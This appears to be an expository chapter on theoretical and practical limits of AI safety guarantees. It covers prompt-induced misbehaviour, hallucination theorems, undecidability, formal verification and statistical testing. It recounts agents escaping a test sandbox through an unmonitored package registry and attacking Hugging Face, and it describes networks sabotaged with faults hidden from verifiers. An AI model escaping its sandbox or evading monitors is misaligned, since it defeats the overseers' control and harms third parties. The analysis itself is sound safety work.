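A more worrying possibility is that the right prompt could make an unlikely behaviour likely. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove this under certain assumptions. They give every sentence a score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) for some behaviour, such as politeness, and write the model's distribution over text as a mixture of an ill-behaved and a well-behaved component:

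P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here α is the share of the ill-behaved component before anyone enters a prompt. A prompt s changes the shares according to Bayes' rule, so the odds of the ill-behaved component become

α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s)

A prompt that is much more typical of the ill-behaved component therefore increases that component's share, just as a few rude sentences suggest that the rest of a document will be rude.

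The theorem needs two assumptions about the components. After every possible prompt, the ill-behaved component's average score must stay at or below some negative number γ. The components must also remain distinguishable, meaning that each additional sentence drawn from P₋ raises the logarithm of P₋(s)/P₊(s) by more than some fixed β on average. Then for every ε > 0 there is a prompt after which the average score of the model's next sentence is below γ + ε. The number of sentences this takes is at most about

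(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

Safety training that makes α a thousand times smaller adds only log 1000, about 7, to the bracket. Wolf and colleagues estimate from experiments with Meta's Llama models that log 1/α is 18 to 30 and β is 5 to 20. If log 1/α is 20, the ill-behaved component starts with a share of about two in a billion. With β = 5 and ε = 0.1, five sentences are then enough to elicit its behaviour.

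There is no known way to extract the ill-behaved component from a real model, so the experiment used a copy of Llama 2 13B Chat trained to be disagreeable as a substitute. When prompted with sentences sampled from this copy, the original model also became disagreeable after about three sentences. A standard instruction to behave well delayed this by about one sentence. Truncated sampling does not protect against such prompts, because they shift the whole distribution, not just its tail, towards the ill-behaved component.

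The theorem requires more than positive probability, although the paper's abstract describes it as covering "any behavior that has a finite probability" within the limits of the framework. A model that ignores its prompt and produces a rude sentence one time in a thousand gives rudeness a positive probability, but no prompt can make it more frequent. The theorem doesn't apply because this model has no component that stays rude once it has started. Softmax gives every sentence a positive probability in every model, but it doesn't supply the two components the theorem needs.

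Later summaries tend to omit these conditions. *Emergence World* (2026), which introduces a platform for long-running AI agents, reports the theorem as covering any behaviour with positive probability in the base model. It combines the theorem with other impossibility results and concludes that safety training and output filters make attacks harder but can't guarantee safety on their own. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) similarly concludes that methods that weaken bad behaviour without removing it can't guarantee safety against adversarial prompts. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) extends this line of work to filters that screen prompts before they reach the model.

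The mixture may be a fair approximation of real language models, since they respond to their prompts and attackers have often found prompts that defeat safety training. But whether a given model fits it has to be tested. Wolf and colleagues also note that attackers need longer prompts for better-aligned models, so a strict limit on prompt length could in theory be a safeguard. Their analysis doesn't cover methods that intervene in a model's internal activity while it runs.

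### Whether language models must hallucinate

Researchers call it hallucination when a language model produces a plausible falsehood. Several papers prove that hallucination is inevitable, but they define it differently and make claims about different sets of models.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) study base models, which are trained only to imitate a large collection of text. They divide all plausible strings into a set V of valid strings and a set E of errors. The training text follows a distribution p that contains no errors, and the model learns a distribution q. The model's error rate, err, is the total probability that q gives to E.

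The theorem compares writing with judging. Take a test in which half the strings come from p and the other half are errors chosen at random from E, and use the model as a judge by counting a string as valid if q gives it a probability above 1/|E|. If m is the share of strings that this judge gets wrong, then

err ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures calibration at this one threshold. It is the difference between the total probabilities that q and p give to the strings above the threshold.

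The proof treats errors above and below the threshold separately. Each error above it has a probability of more than 1/|E| under q, so if these make up a tenth of all errors, the model produces them at least a tenth of the time. Valid strings below the threshold have a total probability of at most |V|/|E| under q. Errors account for the rest of the probability that q gives to strings below the threshold. By the definition of δ, the total probability of all these strings differs by at most δ between q and p. Under p, this total is the share of valid strings the judge wrongly rejects. Adding the share of errors it wrongly accepts gives 2m.

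The bound matters when the judge does badly, errors greatly outnumber valid answers, and δ is small. Birthdays meet the first two conditions, since no pattern predicts the right date and each person has 364 wrong ones. Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary pretraining keeps δ small, because if δ were large, multiplying the probabilities of all the strings above the threshold by a common factor would improve the model's fit to its training text.

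For arbitrary facts of this kind, they derive a bound from the singleton rate s, the share of the N training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer. If |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, then with probability at least 99%

err ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

With a singleton rate of 20%, perfect calibration and 100 million examples, a base model must get at least 18% of birthdays wrong. With a million examples, the bound is only about 8%, because the correction term is larger.

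Kalai and colleagues show that a model calibrated in this sense must make errors on facts it can't infer. They don't conclude that every language model must hallucinate. A program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers could answer what it covers and say "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it would be badly calibrated, so the theorem allows it. Kalai and colleagues attribute the persistence of hallucinations after further training to incentives. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess always has the better expected score.

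#### The argument from computability

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) reaches a much broader conclusion from a different definition of hallucination. It assumes a ground truth f that assigns exactly one correct output to every input string. A model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, its output differs from f's on at least one input.

The proof uses a diagonal argument. Let h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on be any set of models that a program can list, counting each stage of a model's training as a separate model. Let s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on be all the input strings. Let the true function f be defined so that f(sᵢ) differs from hᵢ(sᵢ) for every i, which makes every model in the list wrong about at least one string. If f(sᵢ) differs from the answers of all the models from h₀ to hᵢ on sᵢ, each model is wrong about infinitely many strings. The function f is computable,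 since a program can run the models and pick a different answer.

A single model is a list of length one, so for every computable model there is a computable truth that it gets wrong. But there is no computable truth f that every model gets wrong, because the program that computes f is itself a model that never errs about f. The proof constructs a truth to contradict the given model, so it doesn't show whether that model is wrong about ordinary facts such as the names of capital cities.

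The definition also counts "I don't know" as a mistake unless it happens to be the one output that f allows, whereas Kalai and colleagues count it as valid. Xu and colleagues concede that a model that never answers never hallucinates, but reply that once a model answers any question outside its training data, some possible truth would make that answer wrong. That is correct, but it is also true of a person who says that the sun will rise tomorrow. This is Hume's problem of induction again, and it gives no reason to think that the answer is actually wrong.

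Limits on computation give more useful results, because they show that models fail at specific tasks without defining the correct answers to contradict the model's. For example, listing all strings of n letters from a two-letter alphabet takes at least 2^n steps, so a model whose running time grows more slowly than that must fail once n is large enough, whatever its weights.

Even infinitely many errors can be rare. Suppose the number i comes up with probability 1/2^i, for i = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Infinitely many numbers are greater than 20, but together they come up about once in a million draws. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) use this fact to reconcile the diagonal argument with their theorem that, for any truth and any input distribution, enough correct training examples can make the probability of hallucination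 as small as we like. They also prove that there is a single truth that every computable model gets wrong on infinitely many inputs, which is possible because they don't require the truth to be computable.

The proof of the positive theorem uses an impractical learner. It memorises its training examples and outputs an empty string for everything else, and the number of examples it needs grows exponentially with input length. The theorem also assumes that future inputs come from the training distribution. But it refutes the inference that most people have in mind when they cite the diagonal argument, that a model which errs on infinitely many inputs must err often.

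### Checking arbitrary programs

The claim that nobody can verify AI systems usually rests on a theorem Alan Turing proved in 1936. In its modern form, it implies that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program will eventually halt. If a program H could do this, we could write a program D that runs H on D itself, loops forever if H outputs "halts", and stops if H outputs "never halts". Either output would be wrong, so H can't exist.

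Rice's theorem (1953) extends this to every non-trivial property of the function a program computes, meaning every property that some programs have and others lack. Suppose a program that never outputs anything lacks the property, and another program Q has it. (If the silent program has the property, the same argument works for the opposite property.) For any machine M, we can write a new program that first runs M and then behaves like Q. This program has the property if M halts and lacks it if M runs forever, because it then never outputs anything. A general test for the property would therefore let us decide whether any given machine halts, which Turing showed to be impossible.

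Rice's theorem covers only what a program computes. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) points out that a program can easily check a structural property, such as whether a machine's description has at most 100 states. But safety concerns what a system does. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026), which suggests ethical topics for lectures on computation, applies the theorem to content moderation and to the verification of "aligned" AI and concludes that their guarantees "can never be total".

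Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, give a more precise account of what undecidability implies for safety. They were responding to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had tested the environment beforehand. Let Viol(P, x, s) mean that program P, run on input x for s steps, has done something forbidden. Anyone can check a single case by running the program for s steps. Safety is the universal claim

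for every x and every s, not Viol(P, x, s)

The claim that no input leads to a violation after any number of steps is what logicians call a Π1 statement. Its negation is a Σ1 statement, which a single successful attack proves. A finite list of failed attacks doesn't prove the original claim unless someone knows that the list includes every possible attack.

Suppose an AI model proposes attacks on a program, a computer tries each one, and the search reports "no violation found" if none succeeds within some computable number of attempts. Kang and Kim prove that the search will give this verdict for infinitely many unsafe programs, however good the model is. The search can still be very useful for finding flaws, but failing to find one doesn't prove that a program is safe.

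### Safety, trust and general intelligence

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, use a similar self-referential argument to prove that no AI system can be safe, trusted and generally intelligent at once. Their definitions are strict:

- A system is safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know".
- It is trusted if people assume that it is safe.
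- It is an AGI (artificial general intelligence) if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

In the simplest case, a deterministic system A always finishes running and judges whether other programs always halt. Consider a program G that runs A on G's own code. If A answers that G always halts, G loops forever. Otherwise G halts at once. If A is safe, it can't answer that G always halts, because that answer would be false. G therefore halts. Anyone who trusts A can use this reasoning to prove that G halts, but A can never give that answer. A human can then solve a problem that A can't, so A isn't an AGI. Panigrahy and Sharan extend the proof to randomised systems and to other tasks, such as planning.

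The human's proof assumes that A is safe. Without that assumption, it shows only that if A is safe, then G halts. A could state this conditional without contradiction, but the set-up allows it only the answers "well-behaved", "not well-behaved" and "don't know". A human judge would be in the same position if a program consulted that judge and did the opposite. The theorem also requires an AGI to have a chance on every problem that humans can provably solve, so a system that fails on a single program built around its own answers doesn't count as an AGI. The theorem doesn't rule out a safe and trusted system that outperforms people on every problem they actually bring to it. Panigrahy and Sharan say that looser definitions, under which their result doesn't apply, could still be useful in practice.

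### Why individual systems can still be provable

Undecidability means that no method can correctly sort all programs into safe and unsafe, but someone may still be able to prove that a particular program is safe. Kang and Kim make this point and explain that such a proof usually relies on an invariant, a property that is true at the start, remains true after every step, and rules out a violation. For example, a program that starts at 0 and keeps adding 2 will never print 7, because 0 is even and adding 2 to an even number gives another even number. The proof covers infinitely many steps without anyone running the program. Some safe programs can't be proved safe in a given formal theory, but engineers can avoid them by choosing a design they know how to prove safe.

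*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) likewise recommends that developers build models with guarantees from the ground up instead of trying to certify arbitrary ones ("The keyword here is arbitrary"). The capped dosing network illustrates this. "Never outputs more than 10" is a non-trivial property of programs, so by Rice's theorem no method can check it for all of them. But the answer is always yes for programs whose last step caps the output at 10.

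Turing's theorem also does not apply to a fixed network with bounded inputs and outputs. The network performs a set number of operations and stops, and a digital computer can give it only finitely many inputs, so a program could in principle try them all. For a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and prompts of 1,000 tokens, that means 10^5000 prompts. Verifiers avoid trying every input by checking whole regions of inputs at once, but verification is still NP-complete for ReLU networks, so both approaches are limited by the amount of computation they need.

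Gumbau Mezquita accepts that single finite systems are decidable but doesn't think this is enough for a general intelligence that rewrites itself. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no program can list exactly the logical statements that hold in every finite structure, so restricting attention to finite machines doesn't restore a universal method. Gumbau Mezquita also proves that no algorithm can decide for every safe self-modifying system whether it will remain safe after its next change. This too is a claim about all systems, and an individual system can stay safe through any number of changes if it installs each new version only with a checked proof of safety. Gumbau Mezquita regards such designs as sacrificing generality, so part of the disagreement is about how much freedom a system needs to be "general".

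The distinction matters for AI agents, which run a language model in a loop and let it use other software. Each run of the network halts, but the loop may continue forever. Suppose someone tells an agent to run a program and delete a file when the program finishes. If the agent has unlimited time and memory, predicting whether it will delete the file is as hard as the halting problem. A real computer has finite memory, so its behaviour is decidable in principle, but n bits of memory allow up to 2^n states, far too many to check one by one.

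A sandbox can make the task easier by blocking forbidden actions, whatever the agent tries. Kang and Kim point out that this replaces a claim about the agent with the claim that every way out passes through the monitor. In July 2026, the agents escaped through the package registry, a service for downloading software, which the monitor did not cover.

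## What separates a verified network from a running system

Every proof about software or a neural network concerns a mathematical description of it, and someone still has to establish that the running system matches that description.

### Fetzer's argument and the replies

The philosopher James H. Fetzer (1988), in *Program verification*, argued that verification cannot, even in principle, be a completely reliable way to guarantee a program's performance. On his account, people who talk about proving programs correct confuse algorithms with programs. We can prove theorems about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but a program in a computer's memory is a physical thing with physical effects, and no deduction can guarantee what a physical thing will do.

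Suppose a bedside device in a hospital runs a network f(x; w) that sets drug doses. A proof that f never exceeds 10 mg with weights w does not cover the device if a faulty memory chip changes one of those weights.

In *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, the computer scientist Lawrence Paulson replies that the argument works only against someone who thinks verification makes testing unnecessary. The theorems physicists have proved about planets since Newton are strictly about mathematical models, but the models are accurate enough to land people on the moon. Programmers also rely on a model when they assume the processor and compiler work. Paulson accepts that each such assumption needs support, though not necessarily from a proof.

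Fetzer's conclusion is also logically too strong. If a specification permits every possible behaviour, any device meets it, even an unplugged one, and we can know this without examining the device. Engineers have no use for such a specification, but it shows that we need physical evidence because of what a specification rules out, not simply because computers are physical.

For a useful specification, the argument from proof to device looks like this:

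1. Any device that computes f never gives more than 10 mg.
2. This device computes f.
3. Therefore, this device never gives more than 10 mg.

The first line can be a theorem, in which case it is necessarily true. The second is a claim about equipment, which only observation can support, so the conclusion can be no more certain than that claim. This part of Fetzer's argument holds. The proof is still useful, because without it we would need evidence about the dose for every possible patient, and with it we need evidence for only one general fact about the device. Much of that evidence already exists, since the same type of processor runs millions of other programs and a fault in how it adds numbers would affect them too, whereas a rare flaw in the network's weights would not show up in any other program.

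seL4, a small operating-system kernel, illustrates how far engineers can push the first line towards the hardware. Its developers, the research group Trustworthy Systems, proved in 2009 that the kernel's source code matched its specification. They later extended the proof to the binary code that the processor runs, so users no longer have to trust the compiler. The group lists its remaining assumptions as the places where faults can still occur, and adds that users may expect behaviour that none of the proved properties captures. According to Paulson, the developers still test the kernel's timing, its unverified configurations, and whether its interface does what they intended.

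### Arithmetic

For a neural network, the statement "this device computes f" is usually false if we take it literally, because computers round their results. In the common 64-bit format, a computer can store every whole number up to 2^53, but only the even ones between 2^53 and 2^54. It therefore rounds 2^53 + 1 to 2^53, and the order of a calculation can change the answer:

(2^53 + 1) − 2^53 = 0
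(2^53 − 2^53) + 1 = 1

On paper, both are 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, the same thing happens at 2^24.

Each unit in a network adds up many products, and graphics processors split these sums into parts and add the parts in parallel. The order of the additions depends on the processor, the software library and the number of inputs in a batch, and it can change from one run to the next.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes the exact value of f from the value that the deployed program returns. Careful verifiers round their lower bounds down and their upper bounds up, so the exact value lies between them, but the returned value may still lie outside. For example, if a verifier calculates 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 from left to right, no step needs rounding and both bounds are 1, but a device that adds the 1 before subtracting returns 0. If the verifier followed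 the device's order, it would bound 2^53 + 1 by 2^53 and 2^53 + 2, and its final bounds would be 0 and 2, which cover both the exact and the returned value.

Szász and colleagues prove that this holds more generally. Interval bounds cover the returned value if the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding as the device. If the device may add in any order, there are always sums for which some order the verifier could choose gives wrong bounds. A simple rule such as adding the largest numbers first does not reliably produce the lowest possible result, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding an order that does is NP-hard.

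They also tested real verifiers, using five versions they had made of a network that reads handwritten digits. Each version had a hidden fault that only a certain numerical precision or order of addition activates. The network labelled 98.11% of the test images correctly with the fault inactive and 0.11% with it active. On a graphics processor, one version scored 0.11% when it handled images one at a time and 98.11% when it handled ten at once, with the same software and type of processor.

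A verifier that allowed for every possible deployment would not have certified these networks on any image. Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers in ten set-ups. One of the verifiers was β-CROWN, the basis of the competition winner α,β-CROWN. All ten set-ups missed a fault that appears only at a precision different from the verifier's. They also missed the best hidden of the faults that depend on the order of operations, although that fault never became active in the eight environments tested. Six missed a fault that was easier to detect, and all ten caught the easiest.

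This matters most when users have reason to distrust whoever supplied the network, because someone had to sabotage these networks on purpose. In an ordinary network the effect is usually small. If a unit adds n products p₁, …, pₙ, a textbook result says that the rounding error, whatever the order, is at most about

n × u × (|p₁| + … + |pₙ|)

where u is 2^−24 for 32-bit numbers and 2^−53 for 64-bit numbers. Suppose a unit in the dosing network adds 128 products whose absolute values sum to 10. In 32-bit arithmetic, the error is then below 0.0001, so a proof with a slightly larger safety margin at this unit would cover every order of addition. The margin has to grow as errors pass through later layers, which can make it impractical for deep networks. For the sum 2^53 + 1 − 2^53, the formula gives about 6, so a verifier that used it would have to allow for both answers.

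Language models are more sensitive to rounding, because a tiny error can change which of two tokens with nearly equal scores ranks higher, and all later tokens depend on that choice. Szász and colleagues note that practically sound verification may be possible with fixed-point arithmetic, but they don't offer a verifier that solves the problem for today's graphics processors.

### Software between the proof and the device

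The network on the device can also differ from the network in the proof because of ordinary software errors. A team typically trains a network in one program, exports it to a file for the verifier, and runs another version on the device. *TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) describes how these versions come to differ. Some export tools record the operations of a single run, so they miss any branch that the run did not take. Programs may also use different conventions, for example for padding the edges of an image. A certificate for the wrong convention can be valid but does not apply to the network on the device.

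The vancomycin network has a boundary of this kind. Each of its five readings must first be standardised by subtracting an average and dividing by a standard deviation. The specification includes this step but takes the five averages and five standard deviations from separate files. If a hospital loaded the files from another training run, its device would compute a different function from the verified one, even with the same weights.

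George and colleagues built TorchLean to try to remove such boundaries. Engineers define a network once in Lean, a programming language that can also check proofs, and TorchLean translates supported programs into a single graph of operations. It uses this graph to run the network, train it and prove things about it. It can interpret the graph with exact real numbers, 32-bit numbers or intervals, so engineers can state which arithmetic a theorem covers. But fast execution still relies on graphics processor code outside the proof, which George and colleagues explicitly mark as unverified.

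The verifier is software too, and bugs in it can produce false proofs, as the 2026 competition showed. Rounding errors can also make its results wrong, even when the code has no bugs. Szász and colleagues repeated an earlier attack that exploits numerical errors in the optimisation programs some verifiers use, and three of the ten set-ups gave unsound results. TorchLean addresses this by letting outside verifiers search for the proof but having Lean check the certificates they produce. Sirman and colleagues had no such certificate for the vancomycin network, so their proof has to accept the verifier's answer as an axiom.

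### Premises about the patient

Even with perfect software, the proof would still depend on assumptions about the human body. In Sirman and colleagues' model, a dose raises the concentration in the blood in proportion to D/V, where D is the dose and V is the volume through which the drug spreads. V is a fixed number entered before the verifier runs. If the patient's true volume is 20% smaller, each dose raises the concentration by 25% more than the proof assumes, because 1/0.8 = 1.25. A network that gave the largest dose the proof allows could then take a patient from no drug in the blood to 25% above the safe limit.

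The simulation that produced the training data adjusted V for each patient's age and weight. Sirman and colleagues left this adjustment out of the verified property because it would have made the property non-linear, and their verifier handles only linear properties. The proof therefore uses a cruder model of the patient than the simulation did.

The model also assumes that patients swallow the drug. Hospitals normally give vancomycin intravenously for serious infections outside the gut, because the gut absorbs very little of it. An intravenous dose produces a different concentration curve. Sirman and colleagues present the work as a case study in method.

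The theorem itself also has a gap. Its formula for the total concentration adds up the doses that the network has given, but omits any drug already in the blood at the start. For a patient who starts with some drug in the blood, the theorem therefore limits only part of the concentration. A different theorem with a similar proof could cover the rest, because the requirement on the network compares each new dose with the current level. A proof assistant cannot detect an omission like this, since it checks only whether the conclusion follows from the premises.

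The verifier's limitations also changed the property. It cannot handle the strict inequality that arises when it searches for a counterexample to "at most", so Sirman and colleagues had to use "less than" throughout. The network must therefore always give a positive dose, even to a patient exactly at the limit. To allow for this, they require the dose to be below a tiny number ε whenever the concentration is within 1% of the limit, and count anything below ε as zero. The theorem applies to a real pump only if the pump also ignores doses below ε.

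### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend this kind of proof from single controllers to the most capable AI systems. David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues set out the plan in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), whose co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark. It has three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world
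- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model

The guarantee may be probabilistic, such as a proved upper limit on the chance of harm. The vancomycin study contains all three components on a small scale. Its world model treats the body as a single container, and its specification is the concentration limit.

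Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about symbols, so they apply to the physical world only as well as the model describes it. Fetzer made a similar point, but Dickson adds the practical objection that the threats that worry people most, such as engineered diseases, involve systems too complex to model in enough detail, with starting conditions that nobody can measure precisely enough. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a researcher at Anthropic who helps maintain a widely used software-testing tool, has also questioned proofs of safety for physical systems. An attacker can exploit whatever the model omits. For instance, a proof that a chip never outputs its secret key doesn't cover someone who works out the key from the chip's power consumption.

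Proponents, including Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the proposal, answer that a world model only needs to make cautious assumptions, not predict everything. If a patient's V could be anywhere from 40 to 60 litres, a proof for 40 litres also covers the larger volumes, because a given dose produces a lower concentration in them. Engineers can also choose designs that are easy to prove safe. *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), by Tegmark and Omohundro, proposes that powerful AI should run on hardware that operates only under proved conditions. AI systems would do the hard work of finding the proofs, and people would need to trust only a small program that checks them.

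The caution argument is convincing for the dosing network because we know which quantity to limit and which direction is dangerous. It is much weaker for questions such as whether a new DNA sequence could start an epidemic, because nobody knows what a cautious model would contain. Limiting what an AI system can do helps only if its dangerous effects must pass through a narrow point that people understand, such as a pump or a laboratory's DNA synthesiser. An AI system that advises millions of people has no such point, because its effects depend on what those people do with the advice.

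Much of the visible progress in 2026 has been on ordinary software. Tegmark's Beneficial AI Foundation is working on Signal Shot, a project to verify the encrypted messaging app Signal. The project starts with abstract models of the app's protocols and of an attacker. A world model is manageable here because it has to describe little more than a processor's instructions and an attacker's abilities. This work supports the proponents' claim that AI can find proofs at scale but does not yet test their claim about modelling the world.

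### Proofs written by machines

Formal verification used to take experts years, so engineers reserved it for a few critical programs. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic describes how it worked with the company Theorem and used its own language model, Claude, to prove security properties of 123 open-source software libraries.

In fuzz testing, a small test program feeds a library many automatically generated inputs to see whether any of them makes it crash. Claude proved theorems stating the expected outcome of such tests. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the theorems cover 239 test programs and every input under 64 MB. For each of these inputs, the program ends normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Testing could not have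 established this, because the number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits.

Claude's proofs run to 180 million lines, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026). OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, gives a length of about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 processor instructions. It also reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed. Where a library needed a fix before Claude could prove the property, the guarantee covers the repaired version, not the copies people had already installed.

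The theorems also depend on a model of the computer, in which a single-threaded program with a fixed amount of memory runs under Linux on a RISC-V processor. Most people run these libraries on other processors and with a different version of the standard C library, as Anthropic acknowledges in a passage quoted in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026). Leip's team proved a security property for a program on x86, the usual type of processor in PCs, with the more common C library. This set-up typically executes about ten times as many distinct instructions as the RISC-V one before the program's own code begins. Their theorem assumes, among other things, the exact processor of the team's test machine and no interference from outside the program. It also allows the program to crash during start-up.

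An older objection to verification is weaker now that proofs are easier to produce. In 1979, nine years before Fetzer's article, Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to trust a proof by reading, teaching and reusing it, and that nobody would do this for the long, tedious proofs of programs. Nobody will read 180 million lines either, but a program can check them. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model hallucinates while writing a proof, because a small checker rejects every invalid step. In Anthropic's project, the checker was the core of Rocq, the proof assistant that Sirman and colleagues also used. Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, attributes the renewed interest in verification mainly to AI coding. AI agents write programs that people don't fully understand,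 which creates a need for proofs, and they also make the proofs easier to produce.

People still have to read the statement of the theorem and the model behind it, which can be long. In Google DeepMind's verification of Signal, described in *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof about the app's unmodified code. The proofs show, for example, that Signal's initial exchange of keys stays secret. They rest on about 26,000 lines of specification and processor model that people have to trust, because the proof checker cannot check whether those lines describe the right processor or the right kind of secrecy.

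Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved from proofs to specifications and models. The Ethereum Foundation reviewed the formal verification of SP1, a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly, and described recently discovered gaps. Keles (2026) adds in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people mean many different things by "formally verified". Even the 239 theorems about crashes don't rule out wrong results, since a library that turned every image black could satisfy them.

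Machine-written proofs could narrow several of the gaps between a verified network and a working device. They could show that the code on a graphics processor stays within a stated rounding error, that a verifier never accepts a false property, or that a sandbox has no exits beyond those its designers listed. All three claims concern code that people or AI agents wrote for a purpose. Someone who writes a loop usually has a reason why it never reads past the end of a list, and a prover can turn that reason into an invariant.

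Training doesn't leave reasons of this kind in a network's weights, so a proof about the weights still has to deal with the units' on/off patterns, whose number can double with every unit added in the worst case. Proofs that take less computation still don't provide measurements of a patient's V. "Does not crash" is a sensible requirement for almost any program, but a claim about a dose or a harmful answer needs its own specification.

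## What a series of passed tests shows

When a network is too large for a verifier, or nobody can write a specification of the behaviour they want, people test the model. They need only inputs and a way to judge each output. If the model passes every test, a short calculation gives an upper bound on its failure rate.

Suppose that testers draw n inputs independently from the distribution met in use, and that the model fails on a share p of that distribution. It passes one test with probability 1 − p, and all n tests with probability (1 − p)^n. If p were large, a clean record would be unlikely. Setting the probability of a clean record to 5% and solving for p gives

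p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation 3/n works for large n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The result is a 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate, since a model that fails more often has less than a 5% chance of passing all n tests. If a model passes all 3,000 tests, the bound is 0.0998%, or about one failure in a thousand.

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. By this rule, a surgeon who has performed an operation 100 times without a particular complication still can't rule out a 3% risk of it.

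If the model fails some of the tests, the Clopper-Pearson method extends the same reasoning. Its upper bound is the failure rate at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing that many failures or fewer. One failure in 3,000 tests gives a bound of 0.16%, and two give 0.21%. At 99% confidence, the bound after n tests with no failures is about 4.6/n.

### Critical software

Long before anyone tested language models, engineers found that confirming very low failure rates could take too much testing. A common requirement for civil aircraft is fewer than 10^−9 catastrophic failures per hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that this isn't excessive, because it still leaves about a 10% chance of such a failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. By the rule of three, supporting the figure with 95% confidence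 takes 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. Running 1,000 copies at once would reduce this to about 340 years.

Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, reached the same conclusion in the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a required failure probability of 10^−9 for a ten-hour flight. A system that only just met this requirement would run for 10^10 hours on average before its first failure, which is over a million years for one copy or 114 years for 10,000 copies running at once.

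Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian statistics, which starts from a prior belief and updates it with the evidence. For an observer who begins with no idea of the failure rate, the chance that a system survives another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is

t₀/(t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. Without strong prior reasons to trust the system, an observer would have to see it run for a billion hours without failing before giving it an even chance of lasting a billion more.

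Both papers also examine ways to reduce the testing needed, one of which is to extrapolate from the record of debugging. Butler and Finelli did this for a program whose failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 after the first bug fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aircraft standard, and the program would have to run for hundreds of thousands of years to reveal the last one. Bugs that cause frequent failures show up first, and the rest appear slowly. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of execution.

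Redundancy can make a system more reliable, but the gain depends on how often its components fail together. Suppose three teams each write a version of a program, and the system follows the majority. If each version fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, two of them fail together only about three times in a trillion. But in an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of one program failed together far more often than independence would imply. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are difficult for every team. Measuring the rate of joint failures directly takes as much testing as measuring the failure rate of the whole system. Networks trained on similar data could easily share weaknesses too.

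Less extreme reliability requirements can be tested in practice. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calculates that 99% confidence in at most one failure per 10,000 demands requires 46,000 tests without a failure, and reports that engineers ran a test of this size on the reactor protection software at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Littlewood also recommends treating a program as new after every fix, because the fix may have introduced another fault. Under that rule, tests that a network passed before retraining no longer count.

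Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, say they never set a fixed limit such as one failure in 10,000 demands, although readers often attribute one to the 1993 paper. They say the limit depends on the system and on the evidence available. Butler and Finelli likewise allow an exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. The vancomycin network is such a system. It gives a dose every 12 hours, so 10^−9 failures per hour means one bad dose in about 83 million, and the rule of three requires 250 million clean tests. A network with 9,089 weights could run those in minutes. It is harder to find 250 million realistic patients and a reliable way to tell a good dose from a bad one. Littlewood and Strigini likewise argue that as simulated testing in general becomes easier, doubts about the test equipment and the judging of outputs matter more.

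### Red-team suites

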